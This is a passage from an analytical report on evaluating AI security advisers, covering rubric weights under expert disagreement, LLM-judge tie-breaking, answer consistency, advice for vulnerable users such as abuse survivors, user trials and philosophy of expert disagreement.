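| Puts the most urgent step first | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Fits into half an hour | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Makes no false statements | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covers all the measures experts endorse | 0 | 1 | −1 |

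The short answer wins whenever urgency and time together weigh more than coverage. Suppose the experts agree only that each criterion deserves at least some minimum weight *m*. Four criteria use up 4*m*, and the experts could put the remaining 1 − 4*m* anywhere. The worst case for the short answer puts all of it on coverage, and the best case puts it on urgency or time:

lowest lead = m × (sum of the differences) + (1 − 4m) × (smallest difference)

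highest lead = m × (sum of the differences) + (1 − 4m) × (largest difference)

With a minimum of 0.10, the lowest lead is 0.10 × 1 + 0.60 × (−1) = −0.50. Higher minimums narrow the interval:

| Minimum weight per criterion | Short answer's possible lead | Supported winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.50 to +0.70 | None |
| 0.20 | 0 to +0.40 | None |
| 0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 | Short answer |
| 0.25 (equal weights) | +0.25 | Short answer |

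The experts can disagree about exact weights as long as they agree that every criterion deserves at least 22%, which means that coverage cannot count for more than 34%. An expert who wants coverage to count for 60% would reject that limit, and the evaluator would then know where the panel disagrees.

If each expert has already written down a set of weights, the check is even simpler. An answer that wins under every expert's weights also wins under any mixture of them, because its lead under the mixture is a weighted average of its leads under each expert's weights.

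A rough version of the check can also be applied to HelpBench's published averages. GPT 5.0 had 20 percentage points fewer delivery faults than Qwen 3.6 Plus, but it included 3 points fewer of the good facts and put the important information first 9 points less often. The two models made bad statements equally often. If the four measures are weighted equally, GPT leads by 2 points. If each measure must have a weight of at least 0.10, GPT's lead ranges from −4.6 to +12.8 points depending on the weights, so neither model has a supported lead. GPT leads under every allowed weighting only if the minimum weight is above about 0.20.

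### How LLM judges fill the gap

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether LLM judges notice when a rubric doesn't determine which of two answers is better. It contains pairs of answers to simple questions, such as whether 66 or 11 is larger. Each answer passes or fails each of five criteria, which cover correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. For example, one answer might include all the required working but be too long, while the other is short enough but omits some of the working.

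The instructions allowed a judge to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. They banned extra weights and majority votes. In the cleanest version of the test, the judges received a list of the better answer for each criterion instead of the answers themselves, so they only had to apply the rule.

Six models that anyone can download, all running without step-by-step reasoning, correctly handled all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 ties. In the other 1,345 pairs, each answer was better on something, so the judges should have named no winner:

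| Judge | Named a winner anyway | Chose the same answer after the two swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.9% | 0% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 13.1% |

Many of these choices depended on the order of the answers. In 57% of the conflicts, GLM-4-9B chose the answer labelled A both before and after the two answers were swapped. Between them, the six judges chose the same answer in both orders 577 times, and each time it was the answer that won more criteria, even though the instructions had banned this majority rule.

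Reasoning almost eliminated the problem when the judges had exact scores. Three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments, and they still named the right winner whenever there was one.

Some judges found the task harder when they had to read actual answers. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a leading OpenAI model, the text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, making 400 cases. With the strict rule in its instructions, it never named a winner. When the instructions did not say how to handle conflicts, it named one in 176 cases. In 119 of those 176 (29.8% of all 400), it did not state the assumption behind its choice. It had detected the conflict every time, since its own scores for the criteria showed one.

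Such a choice can be reasonable, since deciding which answer is better overall may involve weighing one quality against another, and the instructions allowed this. But an evaluator cannot check an assumption that is left unstated. The questions were also artificial, with mechanical criteria. On 73 pairs of more natural answers, GPT-6.1-sol usually explained its priorities. It named a winner despite a conflict in 36 cases, and left its priorities unstated in only six of those.

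On the artificial questions, GPT-6.1-sol also followed the majority of criteria whenever there was one. It named a winner in 5% of conflicts with one criterion on each side, 66% of those with two against one and 96% of those with four against one. How an expert divides up a rubric can therefore act as a hidden weight. Suppose a security rubric has separate criteria for covering passwords, updates and backups, but only one for putting the most urgent step first. A judge that counts criteria would prefer an answer that covers all three topics to one that only puts the most urgent step first, by three criteria to one, even though no expert decided that coverage matters more than urgency.

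### Following the rule with different scores

A judge can apply the strict rule correctly and still name a winner when people would not. Pan and colleagues tested two models on 23 pairs of answers for which four people agreed that each answer was better than the other on at least one of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Under the rule, neither model should have named a winner, but GPT-6.1-sol named one in 16 of 45 valid attempts and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. Both models had followed the rule, but they had scored the criteria differently from the people, and their scores showed no conflict.

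For seven of the 23 pairs, at least two people also chose opposite overall winners. In four of those seven, people who chose opposite winners had given identical scores on all three criteria. They saw the same strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently, so more careful scoring would not have resolved their disagreement.

Averaging other people's scores does not recover an individual's priorities. Pan and colleagues used the strict rule to predict people's overall verdicts in 2,707 comparisons. The predictions were wrong 0.6% of the time when they used a person's own scores for the criteria, and 28.8% of the time when they used the average scores of the three other people who had judged the same pair. In a similar test on 2,175 comparisons, predictions from one other person's scores were wrong about as often as predictions from the average, so averaging did not cause the higher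 error rate.

These people rated general answers, and security experts may differ less when they check facts. But the result suggests that it would be misleading to present a panel's average scores as what each expert would have said.

Pan and colleagues recommend *identified-first evaluation*, which separates three questions that a single score combines. The evaluator checks which verdicts the rubric supports under all permitted weights, declares any further assumption used to decide the remaining cases, and measures how often the verdicts match those of the people whose judgment matters. An LLM judge can score the criteria, and a few lines of ordinary code can then calculate the verdict.

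### What it costs to withhold a verdict

A method that refuses to choose will leave some comparisons undecided. Pan and colleagues measured how many with HUMAINE, a collection of 30,425 comparisons in which people rated AI models on four criteria and also named an overall winner:

| Rule | Comparisons decided | Verdicts that contradict the person's | Contradictions among newly decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
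| Better on something, worse on nothing | 78.0% | 0.9% | |
| Wins whenever each weight is between 20% and 40% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Equal weights | 87.8% | 1.9% | 13.1% |

The contradiction rates exclude cases in which the person declared a tie. The strict rule decides nearly four fifths of the comparisons and is rarely contradicted. Each further assumption decides more cases, but the verdicts it adds are contradicted more often. The overall rate doesn't show this because easy cases outnumber the new ones. With equal weights, 54% of the contradictions come from the 8% of verdicts on cases that the 20%-to-40% rule would have left open. An evaluator with a limited budget for human review could check those cases first.

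Security answers would probably leave more comparisons undecided than HUMAINE's did. In HUMAINE, the same person scored the criteria and chose the winner, and people who like an answer tend to score it higher on everything. With security answers, a longer list of measures will usually score better on coverage but worse on effort. Long rubrics also leave more comparisons undecided. If each criterion were equally likely to favour either answer or neither, independently of the rest, the strict rule would decide 37% of comparisons with four criteria but only 2% with 11, the number in a HelpBench rubric with five factual and six delivery criteria. Real criteria are related to one another, so the true figure should be higher, but a rubric of that length needs some agreed limits on the weights to be of much use.

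Those limits can protect a criterion that experts refuse to give up for small gains elsewhere. In another version of the HUMAINE analysis, Pan and colleagues let the criterion for trust, ethics and safety count for up to 55%, while capping the others at 40%. This withheld 238 of the 756 extra verdicts that the 20%-to-40% rule had produced, namely those in which safety was the only criterion against the winner. A security panel could set a similar higher limit to keep clear writing, brevity and good order from outweighing a warning that an abusive partner may notice a changed password. If the panel thinks that no amount of good writing can make up for leaving out the warning, it needs a separate rule that fails any answer without it, since weights always allow some compensation.

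Experts who find it hard to state weights can compare pairs of answers instead, and the evaluator can work out which weights fit their choices. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 people, using up to four comparisons from each. For two people, no weights fitted. Out of 4,847 cases, the method decided 110 more than the strict rule did. The person had named a winner in 106 of those 110, and the method contradicted that verdict in 16 (15%). Four comparisons are evidently too few to capture someone's priorities, and eight did no better.

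Leaving one pair of answers undecided therefore does little harm, but a buyer still has to choose an adviser. Suppose one adviser has the better answer under every permitted weighting on 35 of 100 questions, its rival does on 25, and the other 40 are undecided. The first adviser is ahead, but the undecided questions could put either ahead overall. The evaluator can report all three numbers and show each adviser's total under each weighting that the panel's experts would defend. If the same adviser wins under all of them, the experts' disagreement does not affect the purchase. If the winner changes, the buyer has to decide whether their users need fewer steps or fuller coverage.

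## Tests that do not need agreed priorities

When two advisers tie, or their ranking depends on whose weights the evaluator uses, the evaluator can still tell a buyer something about each one by checking whether it contradicts itself, whether its advice suits the person asking, and what people do after talking to it. None of these checks requires experts to agree on whether a password manager comes before two-step login. But they all rely on experts for other judgments, and experts sometimes disagree about those too.

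### The same question, ten times

The simplest check is to ask a question more than once. Kim and colleagues took real questions from WildChat, a public collection of 3.2 million conversations between people and chatbots. They narrowed it to 1.7 million English messages and used language models to pick out the 14,727 about security or privacy, fewer than one in 100. In a check of 500 messages, 98% of those the models picked were relevant, but the models missed 14% of the relevant ones.

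Many of the messages asked for something other than advice, such as computer code or a reply to a scammer. The team therefore chose 270 that did ask for advice or information, 30 on each of nine topics, and put each of them to five models ten times:

| Model | Average quality (1 to 10) | Questions averaging 7 or higher | Questions answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97.0% |
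| Gemini 3.1 | 8.52 | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% | 97.4% |

The first three models in the table also judged the answers and produced the quality scores. GPT and Gemini each gave their own answers the highest average score, while Claude slightly preferred GPT's. The researchers averaged the three judges' scores to reduce this bias. A stricter method is to compare two models using only the judge that wrote neither set of answers. GPT comes first under both methods, but second place changes. Claude beats Gemini by 0.08 points under the stricter method, while the published averages put Gemini ahead by 0.05.

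To measure consistency, the judges copied the beginnings of the sentences that satisfied each item on a question's checklist. The ten answers to a question form 45 pairs. For each pair, a smaller language model estimated how far the sentences from each answer followed from those in the other. Kim and colleagues counted a question as consistently answered if the average estimate over the 45 pairs was above 0.5.

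That threshold is lenient. Suppose an AI adviser recommends an action in seven of ten answers and advises against it in the other three. Each pair of answers scores 1 if they agree and 0 if they conflict. The seven form 21 agreeing pairs and the three form 3, so the average over all 45 pairs is 24/45, or 0.53. The question would count as consistently answered, although three in ten users were given the opposite advice from the rest.

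Two answers can both score highly for quality and still contradict each other. One user asked whether a website was safe because it used HTTPS, the encrypted connection that browsers have traditionally marked with a padlock. Two of Claude's answers each scored 9 or more. In the first, Claude said that HTTPS guarantees that the connection is encrypted and that the site has a valid certificate for the domain in its address. In the second, Claude said that HTTPS means only that the connection is encrypted. The first is closer to the truth, but a judge who reads one answer at a time has no reason to notice the conflict.

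Both answers also included a warning that phishing sites use HTTPS and advice to check the domain name carefully, so a person who followed either would do much the same thing. A milder inconsistency in Gemini's answers could matter more. When asked twice for the recommended file permissions on Linux, Gemini gave the same defaults both times but added only once that private files need stricter settings. Someone who saw only the other answer might leave private files readable by everyone with an account on the computer.

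### Why the weakest model was the most consistent

Llama 4 answered 263 of the 270 questions consistently, one more than GPT 5.5. The difference is negligible, but it is surprising that Llama 4, which gave the worst answers, was about as consistent as GPT 5.5, which gave the best. Kim and colleagues don't explain this, though their method suggests possible reasons.

The judges quoted only sentences that satisfied the checklist. A false statement would normally fail its checklist item, so it would not be compared. Llama probably had fewer correct sentences to compare, and its errors could vary between answers without lowering its consistency score.

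The three commercial models could also search the web and reason before answering. They may have found different pages each time and picked out different details, whereas Llama had only its training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen also had no web search and was the least consistent of the five.

Finally, a model can be consistent and still give bad advice. Llama wrongly claimed that Google Workspace can delete inactive accounts automatically, and it read "dox", which means to publish someone's private details, as the antibiotic doxycycline. A model that made these mistakes every time would be perfectly consistent, as would one that answered every question with "use strong passwords".

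A high consistency score proves little, but if two answers disagree about a fact, at least one is wrong. The evaluator knows this before asking an expert, who then only has to determine what is true, often by looking it up.

The same reasoning doesn't work for priorities. Suppose an adviser puts the password manager first in 60% of its answers and two-step login first in the other 40%. Two answers would start with different steps 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Each user gets sound advice, and only someone who asks twice will be confused. An evaluator can record the first step in each answer and report how often it varies, but should not count the variation as an error when experts vary in the same way.

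Experts also have some influence on the factual part of the test. Two researchers approved the checklists that determined which sentences the judges compared, and the team chose the entailment method because it best matched their own reading of 50 pairs of answers.

### Grading an answer for a particular person

A consistent and correct answer can still be wrong for the person who receives it. *Safe for Whom?*, by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, gives the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. The answer recommends losing one or two pounds a week and eating at least 1,200 calories a day. That may be harmless for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but not for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

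The researchers tested how much such details matter to a grader. They wrote 48 general questions about health and personal finance, based on Reddit posts, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in the two fields invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, taking into account things like debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 model then graded the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for particular clients. The answers themselves stayed the same. Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

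| What the grader knew | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| User has low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| User has medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| User has high vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

On the researchers' scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. Scores that took the user's situation into account were about two points lower for the most vulnerable people, but higher for the least vulnerable. In every row, the best and worst models were at most half a point apart. For a vulnerable person, the choice between these three models would have mattered much less than whether the answer took their situation into account.

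The adviser knew nothing about the user in this experiment. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. Scores for the most vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a grader who knew nothing about them. Using the facts that professionals considered most relevant, rather than the ones ordinary users said they would mention, made no significant difference. The two lists shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance. However, what people type may differ from what they say they would mention.

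The size of the drop is uncertain because nobody compared o3's grades with those of human experts. A language model grading advice for a poor, ill and lonely client might give any answer a low grade, however suitable. An evaluator could test for this by having a professional write an answer for that client and checking whether the grader scores it highly. If the professional's answer also gets a 3, the grade reflects the client's situation more than the quality of the advice.

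### When the usual security advice is dangerous

Security advice most clearly depends on the person in cases of *technology-facilitated abuse*, in which someone uses phones, online accounts or tracking devices to monitor, harass or control another person. Even changing a password can alert the abuser and provoke retaliation.

Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, collected questions about such abuse from earlier research, Reddit and Quora. They put 193 of them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, and Ruth and Aimee, two chatbots for survivors of abuse. Some questions seemed to come from abusers. For the rest, two researchers graded 139 answers from GPT-4o and 43 from each other model. They checked the answers against guidance from support organisations and manufacturers, consulting about three sources per question.

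They judged 54% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe, the lowest share of the four models, and 74% of Aimee's, the highest. GPT-4o did this badly even though the researchers had told it to put the user's safety first. The most common faults were failing to warn users not to alert the abuser while collecting evidence (88 cases) and failing to warn that a change might make the abuser escalate (80 cases). Other advice was merely useless, such as recommending in 19 cases that the user secure the home Wi-Fi when the abuser lived there or was using spyware.

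In a trial of 30 answers, the two researchers agreed well on safety, with a kappa of 0.73. Their agreement on accuracy is harder to assess. Both rated all 30 answers completely accurate, but in the final results at least 44% of each model's answers had accuracy problems. At that rate, 30 accurate answers would be extraordinarily unlikely, so the researchers probably became stricter later.

The evaluation also included 114 survivors, who rated how confident they would feel about following an answer and how difficult that would be. Aimee's answers gave them the most confidence and seemed the easiest to follow, although the experts had found those answers unsafe most often. Survivors noticed some of the dangers, and mentioned fear of escalation 72 times in their comments. But their ratings of the answers that experts had found flawless did not differ detectably from their ratings of the rest,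 perhaps because 22 flawless answers were too few to reveal a difference.

Newer models still make such mistakes. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions from a Reddit forum about stalking to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ruth and HopeChat, another chatbot for survivors. They classed 19.6% of the 250 answers as damaging, meaning the advice could increase the danger or destroy evidence. For example, GPT-5, Claude and Ruth suggested unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover old messages, without mentioning the risk of renewed contact.

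This lower figure doesn't show that advisers have become safer, because Prakash and colleagues could mark an answer unsafe for leaving out a warning, while Tabassum and colleagues counted only answers that recommended a risky step. AI advisers aren't clearly worse than the alternatives, either. Damaging advice appeared in 17.3% of the relevant web pages that Google returned for the same 50 questions, and in four of 30 relevant Reddit discussions.

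This kind of evaluation doesn't require experts to rank security measures, but they still have to judge what might provoke an abuser, and they can disagree about that too. In the study by Tabassum and colleagues, two coders with social work experience and a computer scientist decided whether each answer took the risks into account. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.27. This was partly because most answers fell into one category, which lowers alpha just as it lowers kappa. A measure less sensitive to this imbalance gave 0.71. Even so, graders who all care about escalation evidently don't always agree on whether an answer has dealt with it.

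### Changing one fact at a time

An evaluator can test whether an adviser responds to a user's situation by asking pairs of questions that differ in a single fact. If the fact matters, the advice should change. If it doesn't, the advice should stay the same. Take the question "Someone has been reading my email. What should I do first?" and add one sentence at a time:

| Added sentence | Expected effect on the advice |
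|---|---|
| "My email already has two-step login." | The adviser no longer tells the user to turn it on |
| "I think it's my husband, who knows the PIN for my phone." | The adviser warns that he may notice a new password, and suggests using a device he can't reach |
| "I don't own a smartphone." | The adviser replaces the authenticator app with something the user can use |
| "My laptop is blue." | None |
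| "sorry for the typos im on the train" | None |

The expert who starts with the password manager and the one who starts with two-step login could both approve this table, because they only have to agree on what each fact changes. They would still disagree about what most people should do first.

Both kinds of pair are necessary. Suppose the evaluator records how often the first step changes when a fact is added:

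| Adviser | Relevant fact added | Irrelevant fact added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same answer | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Picks one of two first steps at random (60% and 40%) | 48% | 48% | 0 |
| Responds to the user's situation | 80% | 10% | 70 points |

The first adviser would pass any test of consistency, and the second would look fairly responsive if the evaluator tried only relevant facts. Subtracting the rate of change for irrelevant facts from the rate for relevant ones reveals both problems. The evaluator should also repeat the unchanged question. If the third adviser changes its first step 10% of the time anyway, a 10% rate after a change in the laptop's colour does not show that the colour misled it. Someone must check whether each change is in the right direction, since an adviser could respond to the mention of the husband by urging the user to confront him.

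A medical trial accidentally produced a pair of messages with an irrelevant difference. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found that two participants had described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. A model correctly told one to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

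Paired questions can miss advice that is bad in both versions. An adviser may stop recommending an authenticator app to someone without a smartphone but suggest something equally unsuitable. The questions also state the important fact, which real users may leave out. A third version of each question could only hint at it. For example, the user could write "someone always seems to know what I've written", and the evaluator could check whether the adviser asks who has access to the user's devices.

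Experts will also disagree about whether some facts should change the advice. A user's age is one example, since some older people know far more about computers than younger ones. The evaluator can leave such facts out without losing much, because there are plenty of others.

### Good answers, poor decisions

All of these tests grade what the adviser writes. Bean and colleagues instead measured what people concluded after using an AI adviser. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each up to two of ten invented medical situations. Participants chose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they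 trusted, often the National Health Service's.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

When tested without users, the models were excellent at naming conditions but mediocre at choosing the level of care, where guessing would have been right 20% of the time. But people who used a model chose the right level of care only about as often as the control group, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

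The transcripts show where the information was lost. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, down from about 95% when the model had the full description. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important details, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. The rest of the loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. Models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking from the suggestions.

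Tests without users did not predict this. The researchers also gave the models medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the corresponding situation right.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Participants were also only imagining their symptoms, so they may have tried less hard or thought more calmly than people who are really ill. Still, the trial shows that evaluators cannot predict how well people will do from the model's performance.

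It also depended on agreement among experts, with three doctors rewriting each situation until they were unanimous about the right level of care. For security, an evaluator could choose situations where the first step is equally clear, such as when a thief is currently logged in to the user's account. When the first step is less clear, experts could list every first step they consider acceptable, and the evaluator could count how many users take one of them.

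### Recording what people do on a computer

Randomised trials that follow people after they receive security advice from an AI model are hard to find. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment that recorded people's actions. Fifteen participants set up a Windows computer with help from a chatbot, completing tasks on passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, encryption and screen locks. The chatbot gave good advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as to choose a password of three or four characters or turn off the screen lock.

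Eight participants followed all of the bad advice, four followed some of it, and three followed none. Participants were most suspicious of the advice on encryption and screen locks, which conflicted with what they already knew. Most of them trusted the suggestion to run several antivirus programs at once, because they already believed that a second program might catch what the first had missed.

With only 15 people, the share who would follow at least some bad advice could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. The set-up also encouraged people to follow the advice. Participants had no internet access to check what the chatbot told them, and they were asked to act on its advice. The computer was not their own, so a weak password put nothing of theirs at risk. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether people would have done better alone.

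The method is still promising, because it records what participants did as well as what they said they had done. An evaluator could randomly assign people to two advisers and check a week later who had turned on two-step login. If 40% of one group and 50% of the other had, the evaluator would need just under 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that counts hijacked accounts would need far more.

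Counting how many users turned on two-step login is informative because company data show that two-step login prevents account takeovers. But if one adviser gets more people to install a password manager and the other gets more people to turn on two-step login, the evaluator can't tell from the counts which group is safer and needs expert opinion again. Some results are still bad on anyone's view, such as users locking themselves out of their accounts or giving up halfway through.

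### Simulated users

Recruiting people is slow, so some researchers have language models play the users. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SP-ABCBench, a benchmark that checks whether such simulations behave like people. Its 30 tests are based on 15 earlier studies of human participants. Four tests compare attitudes, 11 compare behaviour, and 15 check whether traits that go together in people also do so in the simulation. The 12 models tested had average scores between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer and larger models did not reliably do better.

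Some simulations scored above 95 on individual behaviour tests, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Each behaviour test compares two conditions, for example whether people reveal more about themselves on a casual website than on a formal one. If *r* is the rate in the first condition divided by the rate in the second, the published formula gives a score of

50 × r, if r is between 0 and 1

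50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100), if r is between 1 and 100

| Simulated effect | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 0.8 | 40 |
| No effect | 1 | 50 |
| 70% in one condition, 50% in the other | 1.4 | 54 |
| Ten times as common in one condition | 10 | 75 |
| 63 times as common in one condition | 63 | 95 |

The formula gives higher scores to larger effects, whether or not real people showed them. If 70% of real people revealed something on the casual website and 50% on the formal one, a simulation that reproduced these rates exactly would score 54. A score above 95 requires a ratio of more than 63, which suggests that nearly all the simulated users react in the same way. Because an accurate simulation can score low, the averages of 50 to 64 may make some simulations look worse than they are.

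Bean and colleagues tested simulated users more directly by repeating their medical trial with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and medical situation, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. The simulated patients' success in a given situation only weakly predicted how well real people chose the level of care, and did not predict whether real people named a relevant condition.

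An evaluator therefore can't use simulated users in place of real people to measure how many will follow a piece of security advice. SP-ABCBench covers attitudes and reactions to privacy choices, not whether users follow security advice. An evaluator can still use simulations to look for faults before recruiting anyone. For example, a transcript can show that an adviser never asked who else can unlock the phone, even if the simulated user is unrealistic. But only real people can show whether they would understand that question and answer it truthfully.

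## What a trustworthy adviser should say when experts are split

Someone has to decide that an adviser should ask who can unlock the user's phone before anyone can test whether users understand the question. The adviser could instead recommend a first step immediately, explain that experts disagree, or tell the user to call someone.

### Five answers to one question

Suppose a person asks "How do I keep my accounts safe?" and adds nothing else. Five policies would produce answers like these:

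| Policy | Answer |
|---|---|
| One recommendation | Turn on two-step login for your email account. |
| Short ranked list with reasons | First turn on two-step login for your email, because whoever gets into that inbox can reset your other passwords. Then set up a password manager, so that a leak at one shop doesn't open your other accounts. |
| Range of expert views | Some experts would start with your email account and others with a password manager. Both groups think you should do both. |
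| Questions first | Do you use the same password on several sites? Can anyone else unlock your phone? |
| Referral | Ask someone who can go through your accounts with you, such as your email provider's support staff. |

A single recommendation is the easiest to follow, and it uses up the least of the limited effort a user will put into following advice. But the user doesn't learn that many experts would have recommended something else first. If the recommendation is to turn on two-step login for email, a user who already has it gets nothing from the answer.

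The ranked list still has a clear first step, and the reasons let users notice when an item doesn't apply to them. Someone who already has a different password for every shop can see that the second step matters less for them. The drawback is that users have more to read and do.

Describing the range of views gives the most accurate picture of expert opinion, but it leaves the decision to someone who may have asked because they couldn't make it themselves.

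If experts disagree only because they had different users in mind, an adviser can settle the dispute by asking the user questions. However, the user may give up at any question, and some questions require private information.

A human adviser can look at the user's screen, notice that the user is frightened and take responsibility for the advice. That makes a referral the best policy in some dangerous situations, but it takes time and may cost money. It also doesn't resolve the disagreement among experts. In the 2014 survey, two randomly chosen experts had less than half an item of advice in common on average, so the advice a user gets may depend on which expert they reach.

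The policy that protects people best depends on how users react. Suppose 60% of users are better off starting with two-step login and 40% with a password manager. For each group, the better first step prevents 20 account takeovers per 1,000 users and the other prevents 10. An adviser that recommends two-step login to everyone prevents 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 takeovers per 1,000 users. One that asks questions first could prevent 20, but it prevents fewer than 16 if more than a fifth of users leave without answering.

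An adviser that describes both views also prevents 16 if everyone acts and 60% pick the step that suits them. If having to choose stops one user in ten from acting, about 78% of the rest must pick the step that suits them to prevent 16.

The adviser can often avoid this trade-off by attaching a condition to its recommendation, such as "Turn on two-step login for your email, or set up a password manager if you already have it." The user knows which case applies and still has only one thing to do. The adviser should ask questions first when the wrong step could be dangerous. NYU suggests finding out who controls the device, account, network and data, and whether a change could close off safer options.

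### How a layperson can choose between experts

A user who hears both views has to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice, who has no opinions in a field that they would trust, can reasonably believe one expert over another. Goldman discussed five kinds of evidence, and an AI adviser can supply some of them better than others:

| Evidence | What an AI adviser can supply |
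|---|---|
| The experts' arguments, and how they answer each other's | A plain summary of both sides |
| How many other experts agree with each | Survey results, where they exist |
| What other experts think of them, including their credentials | Published qualifications and reputations |
| Their interests and biases | Employers and funding, if disclosed |
| Their track records | Very little, since few predictions in security are ever checked |

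Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to assess directly because they rely on claims that outsiders cannot verify. Goldman suggests judging how the experts respond to each other instead. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. This is weak evidence even when people argue in person, since a practised debater can seem better informed than they are. It is weaker still when an AI adviser writes both sides, because the model controls which objections get an answer.

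Counting experts can mislead too. Suppose an expert endorses a measure 80% of the time if it works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. One endorsement then doubles the odds that the measure works. For two experts, X and Y, Goldman's analysis multiplies the odds by

P(X endorses | works) / P(X endorses | doesn't work) × P(Y endorses | X endorses, works) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, doesn't work)

If Y reached the same view independently and is as reliable as X, the second ratio is also 2 and the odds rise fourfold. If Y repeats whatever X says, the second ratio is 1 and Y's endorsement adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right.

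A minority can deserve more trust than a majority if its members are more reliable or more independent. Ten websites that recommend the same first step may all have taken it from one government page. A user who checks one chatbot's answer against another's may also learn little, because companies train their models on much the same text.

Interests are easier for a novice to understand. Goldman cites a finding that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. An adviser that recommends a product can say who paid for the supporting research.

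Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Novices can't predict the next eclipse, but on the day they can look up and see whether the astronomer was right. Security experts rarely make predictions that anyone can check in this way, partly for the reasons Herley gave. The counts of hijacked accounts at Google and Microsoft are an exception, and an adviser can quote them.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, arguing that novices can't reliably reach a better justified judgment by assessing the experts. If that is right, giving users five kinds of evidence won't help them much, and the adviser should weigh more of the evidence itself. Users then have to decide whether to trust the adviser. Published evaluations can help by giving it a track record that individual experts usually lack.

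### Giving both experts equal weight

An adviser that weighs expert opinions itself needs a rule for experts who seem equally good. One candidate comes from a debate in philosophy about *epistemic peers*, people who are equally likely to be right about a question. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends the *equal-weight view*, that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. On this view, if you are 80% sure of something and your peer is 20% sure, you should both end up around 50%.

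Elga argues that favouring one's own side in every dispute leads to absurdity. Someone who did this could conclude that they were the better judge simply by counting the disagreements and assuming that the other person had made most of the mistakes.

Kelly, who rejects the view, describes a case that seems to support it. Two people with equally good eyesight watch the finish of a close horse race, and each sees a different horse win. Both should suspend judgment until they see more evidence, such as a photograph.

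The main objection to splitting the difference, made in Kelly (2010), *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, is that it ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence makes a claim only 20% likely. One expert reads the evidence correctly and is 20% confident in the claim, while the other misreads it and is 80% confident. Under the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, so the expert who reasoned well has to move as far as the one who didn't. Kelly prefers the *Total Evidence View*, which counts both the original evidence and the fact that two competent people disagree about it.

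The objection matters when experts disagree about whether advice is valid. If half of a panel still supported routine password changes, an adviser that gave both sides equal weight would tell users that the question was open. Under Kelly's view, it could report the experts' doubts and still give more weight to NIST's reasoning and the study of how easily attackers guess a user's next password.

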